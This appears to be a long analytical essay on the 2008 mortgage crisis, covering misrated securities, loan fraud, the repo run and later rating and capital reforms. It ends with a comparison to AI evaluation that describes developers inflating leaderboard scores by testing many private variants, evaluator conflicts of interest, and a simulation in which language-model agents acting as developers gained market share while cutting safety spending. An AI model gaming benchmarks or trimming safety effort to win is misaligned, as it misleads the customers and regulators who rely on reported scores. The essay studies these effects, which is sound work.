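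The study left out CDOs on the grounds that they only redistribute losses on the original securities. That is true of CDOs that owned securities, but not of those that sold credit default swaps on them. The study therefore provides little evidence about the step in the chain that magnified errors most.

The losses were also concentrated in the securities that CDOs bought. Those rated below AAA made up 11 percent of the market by value but accounted for 70 percent of the losses.

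Even 2.3 percent is a large loss for AAA securities. Moody's expected a AAA security to lose 0.0055 percent over ten years, about 400 times less. But an expected loss is an average over good and bad futures, so one disaster doesn't prove that a rating was wrong. Suppose a crash had a 5 percent chance of happening, as Lehman estimated for its worst scenario, and AAA securities would have lost nothing without one. The AAA securities issued from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8 percent, so their expected loss would have been 0.24 percent. Moody's allowed 0.22 percent for AA, so the right rating would have been close to AA. AAA would have been right only if the chance of a crash was about one in 900 or less.

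This rough calculation supports Ospina and Uhlig's judgement that AAA mortgage securities were only modestly misrated. They also think rating standards slipped before the crisis, as Ashcraft and colleagues found.

Government support helped limit the losses. The Federal Reserve cut short-term interest rates almost to zero and bought over a trillion dollars of government-backed mortgage securities, while the Treasury paid loan servicers to reduce some borrowers' payments. The figures for 2013 don't show what investors would have lost without this help. As one commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* pointed out, it wasn't clear in 2009 that losses would stop before they reached the AAA tranches.

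About four fifths of the AAA losses came from Alt-A deals, in which borrowers had good credit scores but gave little proof of income, and the AAA tranches had little subordination to protect them. This fits Rajan and colleagues' argument that a credit score is less reliable when lenders stop collecting other information. But a general fall in house prices could also explain it, since that would do the most harm to AAA tranches with little protection.

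### Who defaulted?

If lending to weak borrowers had caused the crisis, those borrowers should have accounted for most of the increase in defaults. In *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis*, Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2014) compared loans made in 2003 with loans made in 2006, three years after each set was made. Borrowers with credit scores below 660 accounted for 71 percent of the delinquent debt among the 2003 loans and 39 percent among the 2006 loans. The share owed by borrowers with scores above 720 rose from 9 to 23 percent.

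These are shares of a total that had grown enormously. People with low credit scores were still more likely to default, but many more people with good scores were defaulting than before. Adelino and colleagues conclude that borrowers and lenders of all kinds had counted on rising house prices.

*Credit Growth and the Financial Crisis* (Albanesi, DeGiorgi and Nosal, 2018) attributes almost all of the increase in mortgage defaults to property investors, identified as people with at least two first mortgages. Outside the top quarter of credit scores, the share of investors behind on a mortgage grew by 30 percentage points between 2005 and 2008. The share hardly changed among borrowers with one mortgage. An investor hoping to resell has less reason to keep paying when prices fall, and won't become homeless by stopping.

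This is good evidence for the bubble account, since investors were betting directly on house prices. It also shows a weakness in the credit score. The suspected speculators in New Century's pool had some of its highest credit scores, but a record of repaying past debts is a poor guide to what a borrower will do with three houses that are each worth less than the mortgage.

### Was the data accurate?

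Investors' data was useful only if it was accurate. Griffin (2021), in *Ten Years of Evidence*, reviews the research and concludes that fraud and conflicts of interest were central to the crisis. Griffin co-wrote several of the studies of CDO ratings discussed earlier. He also owns a company involved in litigation against banks over mortgage fraud and has advised the Justice Department on such cases.

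In one study Griffin reviews, 48.8 percent of the loans in private-label securities had an inflated appraisal, an undisclosed second mortgage, or a false claim that the borrower would live in the house. Undisclosed second mortgages affected about 10 percent of loans and false occupancy claims about 7 percent, so inflated appraisals account for most of the total. The appraisal figure is the least certain, because it depends on a statistical estimate of what each house was worth. But the 48.8 percent figure doesn't include false incomes, which other studies found to be common.

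The misreporting mattered because loans with an undisclosed second mortgage were 70 to 97 percent more likely to default. Yet securities with more of these loans didn't pay higher interest, which suggests that investors didn't know about the problem. Investors knew which borrowers hadn't proved their income, as Foote and colleagues can reply, but the code for an unverified income didn't reveal a false appraisal or a hidden second mortgage. Banks have paid at least $137 billion to settle claims over such securities, and in settlements with the Justice Department they acknowledged that the problems were widely known internally.

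One possible reason Lehman's forecasts were so close despite so many false entries is that the older loans behind the estimates contained false entries too. If a tenth of borrowers have always hidden a second mortgage, a model fitted to past loans will predict the right number of defaults in a whole pool without identifying those borrowers. The forecasts would go wrong if lying became more common, and the share of undisclosed second mortgages did rise sharply between 2001 and 2006.

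The default model that Rajan and colleagues tested did worse, since it predicted too few defaults even when it included actual house prices. Lehman's table can't settle the disagreement because it has no scenario as bad as what happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 17.1 and 22 percent came from the steeper fall in prices.

Griffin also disputes what the banks' losses show. Several banks had bet against the riskier mortgage tranches while keeping the safest CDO tranches, which they planned to sell later. In his account, they knew the loans were bad and thought they had protected themselves, but the market collapsed before they could sell. This could explain how a bank that doubted subprime loans still lost billions on them. The explanation doesn't apply to every bank, and Griffin acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether top bankers saw the crisis coming.

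The evidence on individuals is mixed. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found that people who worked in securitization bought houses during the boom much as others in finance did, which suggests that they shared the general optimism. Griffin objects that most were junior or mid-level staff, and that someone who expects a crash may still want a house. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank chief executives didn't sell their shares before the crisis and lost an average of $30 million. But the executives who ran securitization received large annual bonuses based on upfront fees, so they could profit from deals that later damaged the bank.

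The bubble account has its own difficulty explaining CDOs. Foote and colleagues report that in 2005 mortgage analysts at UBS showed that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB securities. UBS was meanwhile creating and buying CDOs made of those securities. Its CDO analysts worked separately and estimated default correlation from past market data, which contained no nationwide fall in house prices. A belief that prices would rise can't fully explain this, because the mortgage analysts had warned what would happen if they fell.

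Foote and colleagues suspect a failure of information or incentives "between different floors of the same Wall Street firm", which is close to the metric-chain account. One group studied house prices carefully, but the next group took only ratings and past correlations as inputs, so the first group's work was lost without anyone having to lie.

### From losses to panic

The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 destroyed far more wealth than the mortgage losses did, but it didn't bring down the banks. *Questions and Answers about the Financial Crisis* (Gorton, 2010) attributes the difference to a run on repurchase agreements, or repo. A repo is in effect a short loan with a bond as collateral. A firm sells the bond for cash and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Lenders considered repo nearly as safe as money in a bank.

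Suppose a firm owns $100 million of AAA bonds and borrows $98 million against them each night. One morning its lenders, worried about mortgages, offer only $80 million. The firm must find $18 million that day, probably by selling bonds. The sales push down the price of similar bonds that other firms use as collateral, so those firms' lenders ask for more protection too.

Lenders had good reason to worry, because they didn't know which firms had large subprime losses. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, Gorton and Andrew Metrick used prices for hundreds of securitized bonds to trace how the crisis spread from subprime securities to assets with no connection to housing. Conditions worsened as a measure of banks' fear of lending to each other rose. Both patterns are what we would expect in a run. A shared mistake about house prices would not by itself have reduced the value of bonds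 backed by car loans or credit card debt by nearly as much.

Prices also fell much further than the eventual losses seem to justify. According to Griffin, an index of subprime AAA securities from 2007 fell by 75 percent, but Ospina and Uhlig found that subprime AAA securities from 2006 to 2008 had lost less than 1 percent on average by 2013. The comparison is rough, because the index covered a small selection of securities and investors in 2009 couldn't know that the government's support would work. Griffin also points out that the run came after investors had lost faith in the ratings.

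Even if the run did most of the damage, the measures matter because they helped make the financing fragile. The economist John Cochrane, in his *Week 8 Financial Crisis Notes*, blames that fragility and not the source of the original losses. Lenders accepted thin margins on AAA bonds because the rating was supposed to make it unnecessary to examine them. Once some AAA securities turned out to be bad, lenders could no longer rely on the rating to identify the safe ones, and they could not check thousands of securities overnight.

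Capital rules left banks with little room for such errors. An American bank had to hold capital equal to only 1.6 percent of the value of its AAA securities, so average losses of 2.3 percent would have used up all of it. If the bank guaranteed the securities through a conduit, it had to hold only 0.16 percent, which the 0.4 percent lost on subprime AAA securities would also have used up. Misrating that looks small relative to the whole market could therefore ruin a bank that held only the minimum capital. The run explains why the crisis was so much larger than the losses, but it required both an initial loss and institutions with too little capital to absorb one.

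### Did loose credit raise house prices?

When lenders accept smaller down payments or overstated incomes, more people can bid for the same houses. If this raised prices much, the securitization chain helped create the mistaken belief about house prices that the bubble account treats as a separate cause.

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi argued in 2009 that credit had grown fastest where incomes were growing slowly, which suggests that lenders had become more willing to lend. Adelino and colleagues disagreed, because mortgages still grew in line with the incomes on borrowers' applications. According to the World Economic Forum's *The role of mortgage fraud in the financial crisis* (2015), Mian and Sufi replied that many of those incomes were false. Adelino and colleagues answered that the pattern also held where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had stricter standards, bought many of the loans. Mian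 and Sufi don't accept this test, because places with many such loans also differ in other ways.

Albanesi and colleagues criticize Mian and Sufi for classifying borrowers by their credit scores from 1996 and 1997, when many people with low scores were simply young. Ten years later these people had higher incomes and were buying houses, as people in their thirties usually do. Albanesi and colleagues estimate that age explains 83 percent of the difference in mortgage growth between areas with the most and the fewest subprime borrowers. This weakens the claim that lenders mainly expanded credit to people with poor credit records, but leaves open whether easier credit in general raised house prices.

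Griffin's review compares neighbourhoods by the share of their lending that came from the lenders with the most undisclosed second mortgages. Where that share was large, house prices rose by 60.9 percent from 2003 to 2006 and fell by 32.5 percent from 2007 to 2010. Where it was small, prices rose by 25.9 percent and fell by only 5.4 percent. Measures of speculation didn't explain the difference, but Griffin acknowledges that the comparison doesn't prove the lending caused it. The worst lenders may have gone where buyers were already most excited. The timing also complicates a causal explanation, since these lenders' misreporting peaked in early 2005 but their market share kept growing until late 2006.

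Rule changes provide better evidence of cause and effect. Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani found that lending and house prices rose where authorities relaxed laws against predatory lending. Taylor Nadauld and Shane Sherlund found that when S&P changed how it treated loans from certain states, the supply of mortgages there changed too. A rating agency's decision about its measure could therefore affect how easily people got a mortgage, and probably what they paid for a house.

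Foote and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that if easier credit raises house prices, prices should stay high as long as credit stays easy, so a crash requires an unexpected tightening. They find no such tightening in down payments. In Massachusetts, the share of buyers who put down less than 5 percent was higher in 2011 than in any year before the crisis. But other kinds of credit did tighten. New subprime securities almost disappeared in the second half of 2007, and so did the loans that many borrowers had counted on to refinance.

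A feedback loop could produce both the boom and the tightening. Suppose low interest rates raise house prices by 10 percent. Borrowers in trouble can now sell or refinance, so defaults fall, default models look accurate, and lenders relax their standards. If looser lending causes a second rise half as large as the first, and each later rise is half the one before it, the total increase is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 percent. If each rise is four fifths of the one before it, the total is 50 percent. When prices stop rising, the loop reverses. Defaults make lenders tighten, which lowers prices and causes more defaults.

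Evidence from many countries fits this pattern. *Financial Crises*, Sufi and Taylor's survey of the research, reports that rapid credit growth and high asset prices together help predict crises, and that biased beliefs are part of the reason.

Such a loop makes the gaming and bubble accounts overlap. A lender that inflated an appraisal enabled a purchase at a higher price, which appraisers could then use to value the house next door. Rising prices also hid the effects of careless lending, because borrowers who couldn't pay could still sell. Optimism about house prices made gaming less risky, and may have looked justified for longer because of the gaming. But researchers haven't measured how strong the loop was, and Griffin doubts that the available data can separate the effect of fraud on house prices from the effect of excessive but honest lending. Foote and colleagues admit that they can't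 explain why the bubble began when it did.

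## What checks existed, and have the repairs made since then worked?

Several checks should have exposed the errors before the losses did, whether the errors came from gaming or from faith in house prices. Rating agencies had reputations to protect, lenders had promised to buy back bad loans, supervisors could forbid risky lending, and investors could bet against securities they thought were overpriced. All of these checks worked too late or too weakly to stop the boom.

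### Why the checks came too late

It can take years to find out that a mortgage security's rating was wrong, but the agency collects its fee straight away. Regulation also meant that investors needed the agencies' ratings whether or not they trusted them. As the financial writer Martin Mayer (2010) explains in *Credit Rating Agencies In the Crosshairs*, state insurance commissioners required insurers to buy bonds rated at least BBB, and for most of thirty years the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognized effectively only three agencies. In 2010, after the crash, the three could still set their own prices.

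A buy-back promise works like a warranty. The lender states certain facts about each loan and must repurchase any loan for which a statement was false. This should make lenders careful, but it protects investors only as far as the lender can pay. Suppose a lender with $50 million of capital sells $5 billion of loans, and a tenth of them were misdescribed and lose 40 percent of their value. Buying them back would cost the lender $200 million, four times its capital. Its owners lose nothing more after the first $50 million. Claims also tend to arrive together, when house prices fall and the lender is weakest. Banks pressed such claims against New Century in early 2007 and helped push it into bankruptcy, which left little for investors in its older pools.

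The promises also covered the accuracy of the loan file, not the borrower's ability to repay. If a file stated that nobody had checked the borrower's income, a default didn't break any promise. Investors who suspected a false entry usually couldn't see the file, and often couldn't make the trustee act without the support of holders of a quarter of the securities. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which could inspect the loans they owned, recovered billions of dollars from banks after 2008.

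Supervisors could act before losses appeared. The Federal Reserve gained the power in 1994 to prohibit unfair mortgage practices by any lender, but it issued no broad rules until July 2008, after the subprime market had collapsed. Many supervisors also relied on the ratings they might have questioned. Mayer reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC after the crisis, admitted that many regulators had assumed AAA securities would stay easy to sell.

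Short sellers had the strongest reason to look for mistakes, because they profit when an overpriced security falls. They usually borrow a security and sell it, which was impractical for a small BBB tranche whose owner seldom traded. Credit default swaps removed the need to borrow, but the industry had no standard contract for swaps on mortgage securities until June 2005, and no index of subprime securities until January 2006. By then, lenders had been loosening their standards for years.

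Betting against BBB mortgage securities was attractive even to someone who shared the market's optimism. In August 2005, Lehman's analysts gave a combined probability of 20 percent to the two scenarios in which a typical BBB security would lose everything. Protection at 2 percent a year for five years would have cost only 10 percent of the security's value. More investors should have bought protection until its price rose, and the higher price would have been a warning to everyone else.

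The price of protection stayed low partly because CDOs, which had outbid more careful investors for BBB tranches, were just as eager to sell protection on them. Each bet against the tranches therefore supplied collateral for another CDO. For more than a year, short selling probably added to total exposure more than it restrained lending. The index did not fall sharply until early 2007.

### Making sellers keep some of the risk

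The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform law, required regulators to make securitizers keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk on what they sold. The aim was to give securitizers, and through them lenders, a reason to care whether borrowers repaid.

The American rule allows the 5 percent to be kept either as a twentieth of every loan or as a junior tranche that absorbs the first 5 percent of losses, and much depends on which. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a lender that sold its loans lost $800,000 by calling employers. If it kept a twentieth of every loan, it would still lose about $710,000 by calling, and it would have to keep about 44 percent of every loan to break even. If it kept the junior tranche instead, it would bear the cost of every default, so the calls would save it $2.7 million by preventing 45 defaults at $60,000 each.

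Even a lender that keeps the junior tranche won't make the calls if it is optimistic enough about house prices. If it expects rising prices to reduce the loss on each default to $10,000, it will expect the calls to save only $450,000. Bubb and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Regulating Against Bubbles*, make this objection to the whole approach. They argue that in a bubble securitizers are as keen as investors to take risks, so forcing them to keep some of the risk changes little and may concentrate losses in large banks. They would limit borrowing directly, for example by capping loans relative to the value of the house or the borrower's income.

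Banks' heavy losses on their own CDOs support this objection. It is weaker when the seller knows something the buyer doesn't, as when banks accepted loans that had failed Clayton's review. Retention therefore works better against gaming than against a mistake that buyer and seller share.

Most mortgages are exempt from the risk-retention rule, so they haven't tested whether it works. In 2014, regulators exempted pools of "qualified mortgages", for which the lender must check the borrower's finances and avoid features such as interest-only payments. They had first proposed a 20 percent down payment as well, but dropped that requirement. Securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are in effect exempt too.

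Another part of the law requires lenders to judge in good faith that each borrower can repay. Bratton and Levitin (2020), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, credit the new lending rules with preventing the return of a large subprime market. The rules took effect in 2014, years after that market had vanished, so they can't explain why it ended, though they may help explain why it hasn't come back.

### Taking ratings out of the bank rules

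Dodd-Frank also ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations. As a result, banks' capital requirements stopped depending on the agencies' ratings. In 2013, bank regulators adopted a formula that sets the requirement using the loans in the pool and the tranche's position.

The formula starts with *K*, the capital a bank would need if it held the pool itself, as a share of the pool. *K* rises as loans become delinquent. A bank must hold a dollar of capital for each dollar of a tranche that absorbs losses below *K*. Above *K*, the requirement declines exponentially, but more slowly if the pool consists of other tranches. It is never less than 1.6 percent of the tranche. The table applies the formula to New Century's deal, assuming no loans are delinquent and each has the usual 50 percent risk weight.

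| $100 million of | Capital under the 2001 rule | Capital under the 2013 formula |
|---|---|---|
| New Century's AAA layer | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| New Century's BBB layer | $8 million | About $68 million |
| AAA tranche of a CDO that holds only such BBB layers, with 25% subordination | $1.6 million | About $94 million |

The requirement for the first AAA layer is unchanged, but the requirement for the CDO's AAA tranche is almost sixty times as high. The formula is strictest at the step where small errors grew most. A bank could still exploit its weaknesses. For example, loans to borrowers with credit scores of 580 and 780 can carry the same risk weight, so a bank can gain by buying pools of the riskier loans.

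Other changes moved many conduits' assets back onto banks' balance sheets. Subprime securities, mortgage CDOs and several kinds of off-balance-sheet vehicle have since disappeared, but Bratton and Levitin point out that no rule banned them. Investors no longer wanted these products anyway, so it is hard to say how much the capital rules contributed. Bratton and Levitin also find that risky lending and complex securities have moved to firms that are not regulated as banks.

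### Disclosure by rating agencies

Under Dodd-Frank, issuers still pay the rating agencies, but the law created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year. Later rules required agencies to publish more about their methods and past accuracy. Firms that check loans, as Clayton did, must now give the agency a certificate describing their findings, which the agency publishes with its rating. This requirement is meant to keep findings from being lost, as Clayton's were.

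Mayer doubted that openness would help, because investment banks had quickly learned to game the agencies' published criteria. Congress also asked the SEC to find a way to stop issuers from choosing the most generous agency, but issuers still chose their own agencies.

Research on securities backed by commercial property suggests that rating agencies kept catering to issuers after the crisis, though disclosure may have reduced the problem. Two studies cited in *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (Griffin and Nickerson, 2020) found that agencies new to this market gave higher ratings between 2009 and 2014, and that S&P gave higher ratings in 2012 to win back business.

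### Corporate loans in the pandemic

A collateralized loan obligation (CLO) is a CDO whose pool consists of loans to companies, typically rated around B. Griffin and Nickerson used the 2020 pandemic to test how agencies treat the same bad news when rating loans and when rating the CLOs that hold them. They followed 1,185 CLOs with $591 billion of debt. From March to August, Moody's and S&P downgraded about a quarter of the loans in the pools, but only about 2 percent of the CLO tranches.

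A tranche fails S&P's main modelling test if more of its pool would default in a severe scenario than the tranche could survive. By August, 8 percent of AAA tranches failed, but S&P had not downgraded any of them or put any under review. Moody's had also been lenient. Its own description of its methods implied that about 9 percent of its AAA tranches should have been downgraded by one notch.

CLO managers had made the numbers look better by selling low-rated loans, buying safer ones, and moving into loans with less time left to run. In the models, a shorter loan counts as safer. If a company has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year, the chance of default is 5.9 percent on a three-year loan and 11.4 percent on a six-year loan. But a manager who lends the money again after three years is still exposed to default for six years. 12.5 percent of the AAA tranches would have failed S&P's test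 without the move to shorter loans, and about 17 percent would have failed without the sales of riskier loans.

Selling risky loans can make a CLO safer, although a manager who sells at a depressed price gives up some of the protection below the AAA tranche. The shift to shorter loans is better evidence of gaming, especially because it was strongest in CLOs whose pools had deteriorated most. S&P had also relaxed its criteria in 2019, and 13.4 percent of the deals would have failed the old ones.

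These figures measure whether agencies followed their own standards, not whether investors lost money. The wave of bankruptcies that forecasters feared in 2020 mostly did not happen, so an agency could say it had been right to wait. Griffin and Nickerson both consult on credit ratings, and Griffin owns the consulting firm. A rating error in these deals would also do less harm than in a mortgage CDO, because almost 40 percent of the deal would absorb losses before the average AAA tranche did, and the pool held loans to about 255 companies in varied industries.

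### Private ratings and insurers' capital

The federal order to remove ratings did not bind the states, which regulate American insurers. How much capital an insurer must hold against a bond still depends on the bond's rating. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules, accepts ratings from any federally recognized agency that applies. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, an NAIC briefing by Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), acknowledges that regulators had been relying on agencies "with no oversight".

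Insurers now use many private letter ratings, which the rating agency shows only to the party that pays for them and a few others. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to about $480 billion in 2025. Smaller agencies, such as KBRA, Egan-Jones and Morningstar DBRS, issue most of these ratings.

An NAIC study found that in 2023 private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the assessments of its own analysts. Of 109 securities that switched from an NAIC assessment to a private rating that year, 80 percent moved up and 4 percent moved down. These securities don't represent the whole market, because an insurer has little reason to pay for a second opinion it expects to be lower. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025 for "further editorial work". Fitch still relied on it in a report that criticized smaller competitors, and KBRA accused Fitch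 of misleading the market with research it called statistically unsound. Financial Times reports on the dispute, reprinted in Scope Ratings' *ESMA Call for Evidence* (2026), also quote a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, that commercial pressure on small agencies could "lead to inflated assessments of creditworthiness".

A change in the capital rules provides better evidence. Until 2021, the NAIC sorted bonds into six categories, so a bond rated A− needed no more capital than one rated AAA. It then introduced twenty categories, which raised requirements most for insurers that had bought the riskiest bonds within each old category. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, compares these insurers with others. If insurers wanted private ratings only for confidentiality, as they say, both groups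 should have used them equally. But among large insurers, those facing the biggest increases used them more.

That difference peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Drexler and Polacek suggest that closer oversight helped, since insurers must now give the NAIC the rating agency's written reasons for each private rating. But holdings of privately rated bonds kept growing, so the other insurers may have caught up.

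Privately rated investment-grade bonds also defaulted more often than publicly rated ones, at 0.43 percent a year compared with 0.09 percent. After adjusting for the bonds' other features, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings on these bonds were about three notches too high. They found no such gap among riskier bonds. The estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds of all grades.

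Investors accounted for the extra risk of privately rated bonds. These bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated ones with the same rating, partly because they were harder to sell, and the interest rate predicted defaults well enough that knowing a rating was private added almost nothing. Insurers often paid for the ratings themselves, as many critics of issuer-pays recommend. This didn't make the ratings strict, because an insurer can hold less capital when a rating is too high, just as a bank could with AAA mortgage securities.

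A Columbia Business School paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to The Royal Gazette, the paper found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones of the same grade, and estimated that private ratings were inflated by two to three notches.

KBRA's reply (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026) objects that the Columbia paper counted accounting impairments instead of defaults and ignored their size. It adds that the paper applied a two-notch correction to every private rating, although the strongest evidence came from speculative-grade bonds, about a tenth of the total. The Chicago study answers the first objection by counting defaults or near-defaults. It makes the second harder to assess, because it found the inflation in the safer bonds. Both studies found that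 private ratings are too high on average, but they differ on which ones.

Cox and colleagues add that the problem is small even if the paper is right. They put the extra required capital at $4 billion, or 0.5 percent of the industry's capital. Absolute Strategy Research, a consultancy, estimated that insurers would need another $30 billion to $35 billion to maintain their buffers. The $4 billion is an increase in the regulatory benchmark, and life insurers hold 868 percent of that benchmark. To keep the same ratio, they would need almost nine times as much, or about $35 billion, which is in line with the consultancy's estimate. This doesn't settle whether they need so large a buffer, and an industry average is a poor guide to the insurers that rely most on private ratings.

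Egan-Jones had about 20 analysts and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024. The firm says that defaults on the private debt it rates have been far lower than its ratings would predict, and that its analysts have more than 13 days on average for a new deal. An analyst at another agency told the Financial Times that the agency had been approached with lists of companies that Egan-Jones or HR Ratings had rated BB, and that it would typically have rated them several notches lower.

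The NAIC has given regulators a way to challenge individual ratings. Its analysts review a suspicious rating, hear from the insurer, and can ask a panel of regulators to reject the rating if the analysts' own assessment differs by at least three notches. KBRA noted in June that the NAIC had delayed this power, which was due to begin in January 2026. The NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record a report that the power was operational. It is meant for extreme cases, and a rating that is two notches too high would pass.

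A broader plan to assess the agencies themselves went back for revision in August. The Structured Finance Association, a securitization industry group, had asked the NAIC to respect differences in the agencies' methods (SFA (2026)). The request is partly self-interested but has some merit. If regulators push every agency towards the same answer, they will reduce rating shopping but also make it more likely that all the agencies are wrong at the same time.

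### A choice of credit scores

A recent decision reopens the question of score shopping at the first link in the chain. In 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, planned to require two new credit scores for each loan, one from FICO and one from its competitor, VantageScore. In July 2025 it announced that lenders could instead choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the older FICO score.

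Suppose both credit scores are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. A lender that always picks the higher score raises its borrowers' average by about 11 points without finding better borrowers. The gain would be smaller in practice because both scores draw on the same credit records, and smaller still if a lender had to use one score for all its loans. Fannie and Freddie could subtract the average gain from every score, but this would penalize lenders that don't pick the higher score and give them a reason to do so.

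By December 2026, loans made under the new choice were at most seventeen months old, too new to have the two-year default rates that exposed the earlier models. Someone could detect shopping sooner by recording both scores for every borrower and checking whether lenders tended to submit the higher one. The 2022 plan would have produced those records automatically.

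## Is the testing of AI systems being organised in the same way?

Choosing an AI system is hard in much the same way as buying a mortgage security was in 2006. A buyer can't observe in advance how the system will behave in millions of conversations, so buyers rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and on leaderboards that rank systems by their scores. This creates a chain in which a developer tunes a system to a measure, an evaluator or leaderboard reports the score, and a customer, investor, insurer or regulator acts on the report.

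### How far the comparison goes

The developer, like the securitizer, designs a product partly to suit a known test. The evaluator's position resembles the rating agency's. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and which results become public. The final link, a law that attaches consequences to an evaluator's report, is recent and still weak.

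The comparison fails in several places. A mortgage either defaults or doesn't, so researchers could compare a default model's predictions with what borrowers did. Nobody has a similar record for the harms that the most capable AI systems might cause, especially catastrophes that have never happened. An evaluator could therefore be too lenient for years before anyone could prove it.

AI evaluations also have no market price. Interest rates on the AAA tranches of CDOs gave some warning of later losses, but there is no similar signal from people with money at stake to compare with a benchmark score.

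AI testing also has no tranches, so it lacks the step that magnified small errors most in the mortgage chain. Thresholds can still make a small error important. Suppose a developer will release any system that scores below 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. Underestimating the score by two points makes no difference if the true score is 30, but if the true score is 51, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back.

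Two further differences make the evaluator's job harder. Developers keep changing their systems after a test, so the result can be out of date within weeks, while the loans in a pool stayed the same after the agencies rated it. Investors who trusted a bad rating lost their own money, but an AI system may harm people who neither bought nor used it, which gives its customers less reason to insist on an accurate test.

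### The best of 27 scores

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, shows visitors two anonymous systems' answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, found that developers could test several private variants of a model at once without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 over the audit period. These counts are probably too low, because they leave out Arena's specialized leaderboards for images and code.

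Testing many variants inflates the best score even if nobody cheats. Suppose all the variants are equally good, but each one's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-rated variant will usually be one whose rating was raised by random error.

| Variants tested | Average amount by which the best rating is too high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 11 points |
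| 5 | 23 points |
| 10 | 31 points |
| 27 | 40 points |

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) approximates the best of *N* scores as μ + σ√(2 ln *N*), where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. For 27 variants, this puts the best score 51 points above the average, while the exact figure is 40. The gap grows quickly with the first few variants and then slowly, so limiting developers to five variants would still leave more than half of it.

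According to Dave and colleagues, simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* show that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. On the chess rating scale, a 50-point lead means winning 57 percent of comparisons. Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that people treat even differences of 5 to 20 points as important.

Variants normally differ in quality too, so some of the gain is real. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 ratings will be about 57 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect a better model. Arena could remove the other half by collecting new votes on the chosen variant and discarding the old ones. But new votes would not help if the developer chose the variant because it flatters visitors, since new visitors would favour it for the same reason.

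This is the same regressional failure as in rating shopping. An issuer had to find several agencies that disagreed, but a developer can create the variation on a single leaderboard by submitting more models.

### Evaluators with something to sell

Some companies that rank AI systems also sell training data to the systems' developers. Bansal and Maini give the example of Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own leaderboard. Such a company might design its tests to suit a client, but Bansal and Maini asked whether bias would appear even if everyone acted in good faith.

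The researchers used two AI models of similar ability, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the expert staff of two evaluation companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' responses to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 percent of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39 percent of the time. When these preferences were converted into ratings, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as judge and 81 points behind with Claude as judge.

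The experiment doesn't show which judge was right, because there is no outside record of quality to check their judgments against. It also used AI models in place of human experts, and Bansal and Maini did not see this effect in Scale's actual rankings. Still, it shows how an evaluator could unintentionally favour a client by sharing the tastes that shaped the client's training data.

### A simulation of evaluators that depend on developers

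Dave and colleagues simulated a market to study how such arrangements might affect everyone else. It contains six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, and runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as coding and safety. Each benchmark gives the areas different weights, which the developers must infer from their scores. Consumers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the developer's true abilities and their own needs. The researchers measured the gap between scores and satisfaction.

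They then made the evaluator a company that earns money from developers, which changed four things:

- Developers could pay for up to ten submissions a round, and only the best score counted.
- Paying developers got early information about new benchmarks, which moved their estimates of the hidden weights 70 percent of the way to the weights used for scoring. A developer that thought coding counted for 30 percent of a test, when it really counted for 50, would now estimate 44.
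- Developers with rich backers received extra money for submissions.
- The evaluator collected the fees and could also attract investment.

In one version of the simulation, language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. The gap between scores and satisfaction widened in both runs of this version, by 0.011 and 0.008, on a scale where developers' initial abilities ranged from about 0.08 to 0.55. One developer gained an average of 8 percentage points of market share while reducing the share of its budget spent on safety by 2 points. The market became slightly less concentrated. In 30 runs of another version, where decisions followed fixed rules, it became slightly more concentrated, though chance could easily explain that result.

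Two runs are too few to establish the size of any effect. The researchers also chose the 70 percent figure to make the effect large enough to detect. They removed the usual score-reporting delay, which would have weakened the effect. The wider gap is close to what picking the best score would produce anyway, since extra submissions raise scores without making any model more useful.

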